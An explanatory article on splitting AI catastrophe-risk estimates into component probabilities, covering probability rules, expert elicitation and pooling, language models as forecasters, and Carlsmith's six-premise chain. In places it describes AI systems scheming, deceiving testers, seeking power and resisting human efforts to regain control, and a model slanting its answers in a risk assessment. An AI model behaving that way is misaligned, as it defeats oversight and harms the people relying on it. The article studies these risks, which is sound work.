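# Splitting AI Risk Judgments into Parts and Combining Them by Formula

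## How a risk judgment is split, and the probability rules that recombine it

Many estimates of risk from artificial intelligence concern events that have never happened, so nobody can calculate them from past cases. Instead, an expert can estimate the overall risk directly, considering everything at once. Alternatively, people can estimate parts of the risk, such as how likely one step of an attack is to succeed, and use a formula to combine their answers into an overall figure.

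Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that someone uses an AI model to cause a disaster within the next few years. The analyst decides that this requires three things: a sufficiently capable model exists (probability 0.5), its safeguards fail given that it exists (0.2), and the attack succeeds given both (0.1). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.01, or one chance in a hundred.

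These figures are invented, but people do multiply probabilities this way. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply methods from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. They multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it. For novel and rare events, they ask for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of point probabilities such as 0.01.

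### Three jobs, one of them mechanical

Producing the 0.01 estimate took three separate steps. Someone chose the structure, meaning which events to include and how they connect. Someone then supplied the component judgments of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Finally, a combining rule, in this case multiplication, produced the result.

Only the third job is mechanical. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) count a method as mechanical if its predictions are precisely reproducible, whatever its inputs. One of their examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff rated 30 items, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and the scale's author set the weights by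 judgment. The scale still counts as mechanical because anyone who added up these impressionistic ratings would get the same total.

People supply the structure of a risk model as well as its numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, distinguish "scenario building", which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, from "risk estimation", which attaches likelihoods and severities to those steps. The cyberattack models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how much choice scenario building involves. They picked nine scenarios out of many possible combinations of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and dropped any tactic whose failure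 would not clearly stop the attack. They sometimes fixed reconnaissance at 100 percent, and sometimes left out the evasion of defences because other steps already covered it.

When a tactic breaks down into several techniques, Murray and colleagues also decide how the techniques combine. The attacker may need all of them to work (AND), may try all of them and need only one to work (OR), or may get to try just one (CHOICE). If two independent techniques have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the tactic succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 under AND and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44 under OR. Under CHOICE, the probability is 0.25 if the attacker picks each technique half the time. The same two estimates can therefore give results that differ by a factor of about seven, depending on the researchers' judgment about which rule applies.

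Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, involve the same kind of decision. Their writers divide the main claim into subclaims, support each one, and look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if correct, would undermine a claim or a step of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example about an AI agent that writes product code for a company named RobotCorp. One claim is that harms arising without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The paper splits this into harm from mistakes and harm from scheming by the agent, and allots 1 in 40,000 to each. Allotting 1 in 25,000 to one and 1 in 100,000 to the other would give the same total. These numbers are targets, whereas the 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 above were estimates. The paper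 starts from the desired total and works down to what each part may contribute, but it has not yet set the allocations one level further down, under scheming.

### The combining rules

The multiplication in the opening example is an application of the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Here P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A is true. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the chain rule for two events and calls it essential to all computations of the chances of scenarios, because it accounts properly for dependence. Two events are dependent when learning about one changes the probability of the other. The chain rule accounts for this because each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier events, so the rule is exact however strongly the events depend on one another. It is also exact whatever order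 the events are taken in, though changing the order means asking the experts different questions.

The expert has to keep the condition in mind, or they will answer a different question. The 0.1 in the example is the success rate of such attacks in a world where a capable model exists and its safeguards have failed, not their success rate in general.

A chain gives the probability of a single route to disaster. To cover several routes, the law of total probability splits the possibilities into cases that do not overlap, multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of disaster in that case, and adds the results. Suppose that attacks succeed with probability 0.01 even when the safeguards hold. Given a capable model, the probability of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. Suppose also that attackers without a capable model succeed with probability 0.001. The overall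 probability becomes 0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0145, which is 45% higher than the chain's 0.01. The increase comes entirely from adding two routes that the chain left out, because the chain's component judgments are unchanged.

Bayes's theorem updates a probability in light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A 0.2 probability that the safeguards will fail is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks the system to test it, spends a week and finds no way through. If this result has probability 0.3 when the safeguards will fail and 0.9 when they will hold, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the odds of failure drop to 1 to 12.

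To convert odds back into a probability, the first number is divided by the sum of both. In the medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, odds of 3 to 4 that a patient is sick become 3/7, or 0.43. Odds of 1 to 12 become 1/13, or about 0.077. Replacing 0.2 with 0.077 and keeping the other two judgments unchanged lowers the probability of disaster from 0.01 to about 0.004.

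What if a second red team also finds nothing? Whether its result deserves the same weight depends on conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is settled, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other:

P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)

If the two teams' results are independent in this sense, both when the safeguards will fail and when they will hold, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds of failure fall to 1 to 36, a probability of about 0.027. If the second team only reran the first team's attacks, the first team's result already determined the second's, so the second likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.077.

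Conditional independence also reduces the number of earlier steps that each probability in a chain must be conditioned on. In principle, the tenth step of an attack needs a probability conditional on the previous nine, which is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to condition each step only on the one before it. They justify this by noting that failure at any step means the whole attack fails, but that alone doesn't guarantee that multiplying these simpler probabilities gives the exact result. The product is exact if the earlier steps add no information about the next one once the latest is known, or if reaching a step already implies having passed all the earlier ones. Otherwise it is an approximation.

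A Bayesian network puts these assumptions into a diagram. Each variable has a probability table, arrows mark direct dependence, and a missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence. When someone enters new evidence for one variable, the software recomputes the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls this process belief updating and recommends it for combining expert assumptions with observations.

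### If the three figures were unconditional

Suppose a less careful analyst asked three specialists separately how likely a capable model is, how likely safeguards are to fail, and how likely an attack is to succeed. The answers are again 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, but each specialist answered without assuming anything about the other events. Multiplying the answers now requires the events to be independent, which nobody has claimed.

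Without any knowledge of dependence, the most that follows is a range. The Fréchet bounds give the lowest and highest values that the probability of all n events together can take:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

For the three figures, the sum is 0.8 and n − 1 is 2, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is the smallest figure, 0.1. The joint probability can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, and the product, 0.01, is one point in that range. The joint probability is 0.1 if attacks succeed only when safeguards have failed and safeguards fail only when the model is capable, which is plausible. It is 0 if the three never occur together, for instance because safeguards fail only on weak models.

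The range is much narrower when every part is likely. Three events with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or 0.729 if they are independent. The lower bound is 0.7 because the chance that at least one of them fails to happen is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. Similarly, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no lower than the largest of their probabilities and no higher than the sum. The RobotCorp allocation is therefore sound however mistakes and scheming depend on each other, since the chance of either stays below 1 in 20,000 if each stays below 1 in 40,000.

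### Why nobody can score the final number

Weather forecasters can check how good their probabilities are. One check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed another check, a score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no events, the score is now usually calculated as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

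Both checks need outcomes, and there is none yet for a catastrophe that has not happened. Waiting for the forecast period to end is of limited help, because if no disaster occurs, the lowest forecast gets the best score, whether or not it was reasonable. A forecast of 0.01 would score 0.0001, a forecast of 0.001 would score 0.000001, and a forecast of zero would beat both. Checking calibration requires a group of comparable events, and the group must be large if the events are rare. If the true chance of disaster is 1 percent each time, a hundred independent trials will still pass without one about 37 percent of the time.

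Forecasters can instead be scored on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. By the time of *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a good short-run record gave little reason to prefer one person's estimate of catastrophic risk to another's.

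Some of the parts are easier to check than the whole. A laboratory can test how often safeguards fail, and Touzet and colleagues consider it an advantage of numerical estimates that analysts can compare them with incident data and with studies of how much AI helps attackers. A good score on one part is not evidence that the other parts, or the structure that joins them, are correct.

### The case for splitting

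People who split risk judgments hope that doing so will make the judgments more accurate and easier to audit, and will show where people disagree. All three benefits still need to be tested in practice.

Splitting a risk judgment is supposed to improve accuracy because nobody is an expert on the whole question. Paté-Cornell holds that experts are generally best used only on the parts of an analysis where they have true experience and knowledge, and splitting the question makes this possible. But each added part has its own error, which the formula carries into the total. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than other kinds, and they warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise. Whether split estimates are more accurate than direct ones has to be tested by experiment.

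The case for splitting a judgment looks stronger when someone has to audit it. A reader who sees the 0.2 for failed safeguards can ask what tests support it, instead of just accepting or rejecting a final 0.01. Touzet and colleagues say that Bayesian networks make a model's assumptions "transparent and auditable", but this applies only to assumptions that someone wrote down. The first version of the example left out two routes, and an auditor who checked only its numbers would have passed it.

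Murray and colleagues hope that published figures will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". A second analyst whose parts are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1 puts the risk at 0.001, a tenth of the first analyst's figure. The two disagree only about safeguards, so they know which evidence to look for. A third analyst with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 arrives at 0.01, matching the first analyst's total but none of the parts. These comparisons work only if the analysts divide the problem in the same way.

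## Getting the component judgments from experts and language models

An expert cannot give a useful probability for "the safeguards fail" without knowing which safeguards, against what attacks and by when. A component question is answerable if it has a defined event, a date, a stated condition and an outcome that someone else could check. The 0.2 in the opening example might be the answer to this question: "If a company releases a model before 2028 that passes a named test of hacking skill, will anyone outside the company publish, within six months of the release, a method that makes the model carry out ten listed prohibited tasks?" Here, a model counts as capable if it passes the hacking test, and its safeguards count as having failed if someone publishes such a method in time. If no company releases such a model, the question is void and nobody's answer is scored.

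Some component questions never resolve, however carefully they are worded. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish forecasts of events from estimates of rates under assumptions, such as the chance that an attacker with specified skills succeeds against a defended target. One successful attack is consistent with many underlying rates, so it can't establish whether an estimate of 0.1 was good. Misreading a condition does more damage in these questions because no later outcome will reveal the mistake.

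Lorenz and Fritz found such a misreading when they gave language models the ransomware questions that human experts had answered for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The briefing stated that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay about $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but it didn't say so explicitly. In each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. After Lorenz and Fritz spelled out the condition, the estimates from the panel that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability.

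### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The standard way to put the questions to a panel of experts is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing, and each expert privately returns an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, including the reasoning behind outlying answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stabilize or the planned rounds are complete.

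Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panelist to sway the others by reputation alone, but it does not stop people from drifting towards the group average. When a panel converges, it is hard to tell whether good arguments or conformity caused it. Delphi is also slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts over several years.

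The IDEA protocol lets the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for its four steps:

- *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question and the evidence and gives a private first estimate. For a quantity, this usually means the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies in that range.
- *Discuss.* The experts see one another's answers and, with a facilitator, compare evidence and sort out different readings of the question. They do not have to agree.
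- *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
- *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second estimates by a formula, often a simple average.

Asking experts for the two ends of the range before their best guess makes them think about how they could be wrong in either direction, which counteracts overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to every parameter in a risk model. Because specialists may have little practice with probabilities, it adds simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters join the discussion to question the specialists' reasons.

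A facilitator can run Delphi or IDEA without knowing which experts are good at these judgments. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is meant to identify them. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon know. For each question they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, the values they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

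With 20 seed questions, the true answer should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's 5th percentile once, between the 5th and 50th nine times, between the 50th and 95th nine times, and above the 95th once. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow and whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006. To get each expert's weight, the facilitator multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, since any expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If these two experts are equally informative, the first gets about a hundred times the weight of the second. Experts below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

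Performance weighting does not always change the result much. Lorenz and Fritz revisited a 2019 study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's protocol to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight median, at about 120 millimetres. The method also depends on finding seed questions that resemble the real ones. It is doubtful that such questions can be found for AI catastrophe, because accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with long-term risk beliefs in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

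### How the list of parts changes the answers

These protocols govern how experts answer, but whoever writes the questions has already chosen the parts. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how much that choice matters. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

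People who saw the full tree gave 7.8 failures to "all other problems" and 39.0 to three of the named branches together: the starting system, the ignition system, and mischief or vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have received about 46.8 failures, but it received 14.0. Only about 6 of the 39 missing failures moved there, and the rest went to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics made the same kind of error.

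Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail under the existing branches had little effect.

Tversky and Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

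P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If someone unpacks A into parts that do not overlap, the total support of the parts is at least as great as the support of A, and usually greater. Listing the parts brings to mind possibilities that the general description did not, or makes those possibilities more vivid. People give "all other problems" too little support because the phrase does not mention the ignition, the starter or vandals.

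In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a person had died of various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58 percent. When the question listed the parts, the averages were 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. Unpacking "unnatural causes" raised its total from 32 to 53 percent. About 92 percent of deaths were natural, so unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

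An analyst who lists three routes to an AI disaster and adds "any other route" should therefore expect the last item to receive too little probability. The analyst should also expect the total for a route to rise when it is split into five, even if nobody has learned anything new. One check is to give different lists to different experts. If their totals differ, part of the estimate comes from how the routes were listed.

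### Asking 272 experts about whole risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent elicitation on AI risk, a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts judged each of 24 risks without splitting it into causal steps. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual, and again assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

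These are direct judgments. An expert who estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks has to weigh capabilities, attackers and defences mentally, and readers cannot see how. The expert's written reasons help, but readers cannot calculate the estimate from them.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent. With precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 percent, and every risk stayed above 5 percent.

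There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The definitions of the harm levels also left a gap. In the pilot, catastrophe began at $10 billion, and Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss didn't fit any level.

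The 24 figures also cannot be added up. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under either dangerous capabilities or weapons, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. They did not ask for the probability that at least one occurs. For 18 risks with a 10 percent chance each, that probability would be 85 percent if the risks were independent, but it could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent depending on how they were related. Support theory suggests that the answers to 24 separate questions would add up to more than the answer to a single question about AI catastrophe, but this study did not ask that single question.

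### Pooling the answers

Saeri and colleagues report means, although their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A few very high answers can pull a mean up, so the choice of pooling rule affects the reported estimate. Suppose three experts put the probability of an event at 1, 10 and 50 percent. The arithmetic mean is 20.3 percent and the median is 10 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts the answers to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1, multiplies them, takes the cube root, which is about 0.104, and converts the result back to a probability of 9.4 percent.

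The table shows what happens when one of the experts gives a more extreme answer.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

When one answer drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by more than three quarters. The median stays the same, which prevents a careless extreme answer from distorting the result but also discards the information in a well-founded one.

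The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert, because the law of total probability then gives that mean. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If all three experts accept a likelihood ratio of one third, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 9.6 percent and pooling first gives 7.8 percent.

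Pooling can also correct people's known tendency to pull probabilities towards 50 percent. Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, asked 145 people 40 general-knowledge questions, such as what share of the world's population grew up speaking English, and another 145 people 40 questions about football matches. Their model assumes that people shrink the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Someone who shrinks them by half would report a true 1 percent as about 9 percent. The model estimated each person's distortion and expertise without using the true answers, and its pooled estimates beat both the mean and the median in both experiments. This correction matters for AI risk because many of the component probabilities are small. But few of the true answers in these experiments were below 2 percent, so the results offer little guidance on how far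 to correct an estimate of one in ten thousand.

#### Multiplying before or after pooling

When a risk is split into several components, the analyst has to choose whether to multiply the components or average the experts first. Suppose one expert gives safeguards a 0.9 chance of failing and an attack a 0.1 chance of succeeding once they have failed, while another expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each expert's product is 0.09, so the average of the products is also 0.09. If the analyst averages each component first, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, almost three times the risk implied by either expert's judgments.

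The error can go the other way. If one expert says 0.9 and 0.9 and the other 0.1 and 0.1, the component averages are still 0.5 and their product is still 0.25. The experts' own products are now 0.81 and 0.01, with an average of 0.41. In general,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

where the covariance measures whether experts who give high answers on one component also give high answers on the other. It is −0.16 in the first case and +0.16 in the second. A geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives 0.09 in either order in both cases, but the geometric mean of odds does not have this property.

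Multiplying each expert's own estimates together before pooling keeps that person's view of the problem intact. But it requires everyone to answer every question, including those outside their field, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the same group of experts for a whole model, partly because estimating some parameters helps them estimate the others. If different specialists answer different parts, the analyst has to pool the answers to each part before multiplying.

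### Language models as estimators

Few experts know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists considered two substitutes: skilled generalist forecasters and language models playing the part of experts. Researchers have already tried simulated panels on cyberattack models and a safety case.

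Language models have quickly caught up with superforecasters on questions that resolve. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on its continuously updated test, ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. But those questions had already resolved, so information about the outcomes could have leaked into the system's searches. By July 2026, several systems had matched superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

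Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, so the institute has to extrapolate from those answers to compare them with today's models. The models also see market prices for some questions and may copy them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this and found that no forecaster on the benchmark, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the price it was given.

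Live tournaments avoid the problem of an old baseline by comparing bots with current human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus has its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions, and scores the bots relative to the humans, with zero meaning equal performance. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 in the newest round, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Pooling all 274 bots instead of the best ten gave −12.08, so the full panel did much worse than the selected one.

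*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that recalibrating forecasts on the log-odds scale, with a correction similar in spirit to Lee and Danileiko's, improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

Tournament questions resolve within months, but many components of a risk model never do, so Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on similar quantities with known values. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the panels running on GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks,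 so the estimates relied on knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

The uncertainty ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends always correcting such ranges with conformal prediction, which widens them according to how badly earlier ranges missed known answers. It advises collecting at least 15 known answers for each model and subject area. Such answers, like Cooke's seed questions, are hard to find for unprecedented events.

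A panel of simulated experts is also less varied than it looks. Lorenz and Fritz gave their panelists different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 points after seeing the summary. Changing the model therefore adds more variety than changing the persona. Five personas on one model are closer to one expert than to five, and judges who share errors can agree closely and all be wrong.

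Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimator may be the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A model that recognises a risk assessment might slant its answers, and a panel of similar models might not detect this. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining the models' estimates with human oversight and checking those estimates against outside evidence where any exists.

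## Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

The best-known chain of probabilities for AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the probability that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a considered view of how dangerous advanced AI might be. The component probabilities are his own judgments.

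The worry is about AI systems that make and carry out plans. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal happens to be. If its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, it may take power from people and resist their efforts to get it back. Carlsmith splits this worry into six premises, each with a probability:

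1. *Timelines* (65 percent). It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, that plan, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people.
2. *Incentives* (80 percent). People have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty* (40 percent). It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
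4. *High-impact failures* (65 percent). Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. *Disempowerment* (40 percent). The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good.
6. *Catastrophe* (95 percent). This loss destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had.

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chain rule applies:

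0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Multiplying the probabilities up to any step in the chain gives the probability that events reach that step. On these figures, there is a 13.5 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and a 5.4 percent chance that humanity loses power.

The two lowest figures, for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower the total the most. Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty covers only the conditions a system would meet once deployed. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly under any conditions, but developers may be able to restrict the conditions it meets. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system successfully deceives its testers. On disempowerment, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane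 Katrina, and that disasters on this scale could lead to recalls, regulation and international agreements. He still gives disempowerment a 40 percent probability because a world that has allowed such a disaster is already in serious trouble.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all six premises, such as one that begins when someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system.

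In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase, because the product would be only 7.9 percent even if the timelines figure were 100 percent. He must also have raised a later premise or given more weight to other routes. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written before he joined the AI company, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. This estimate has no end date or breakdown.

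### How reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, most of them for the same six premises. Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, later asked its superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the premises. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts. The table compares these with Carlsmith's original figures and those of three reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad.

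| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% |
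| Stated overall risk | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Splitting a judgment into parts can sometimes show exactly where two people disagree. Aschenbrenner's overall probability is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but they gave the same figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. The whole gap comes from the other three premises, because Aschenbrenner expected longer timelines, thought society would find it easier to regain control, and doubted that AI systems that took over would have values much worse than ours.

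Two people can also reach the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2 percent. Wallace gave the premise about timelines a probability of 10 percent and the one about high-impact failures 95 percent, while the reviewer gave them 90 and 10 percent.

Kokotajlo's probability is higher than Carlsmith's on every premise, but never by more than a factor of 2.4. Together, these differences make his product more than eight times Carlsmith's. This looks more like a difference in general outlook than a dispute about one premise.

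The superforecasters' product is about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, mostly because of the last two premises. Their figures for the first four premises imply a 10.4 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, close to his 13.5 percent. The last two figures, which cover what happens after that damage, multiply to 2 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for Carlsmith. Carlsmith considers the catastrophe premise largely a matter of ethics, so he has less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Overall, he moved only somewhat towards their view.

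The superforecasters' answers also show how much the wording of a premise can matter. They gave an 80 percent chance that the systems in the timelines premise become feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith questions whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. Using 40 percent for the timelines premise would halve the product of the superforecasters' answers.

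#### Products and direct judgments

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median for all six together was 1 percent. This fivefold gap could come from the way the forecasts were pooled, so it does not show that multiplication understated the risk. Multiplying the median for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' own products, and the same is true of means. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a second gives 0.9 and 0.1, and a third gives 0.1 and 0.1. The medians multiply to 0.01, but the median of the three products is 0.09.

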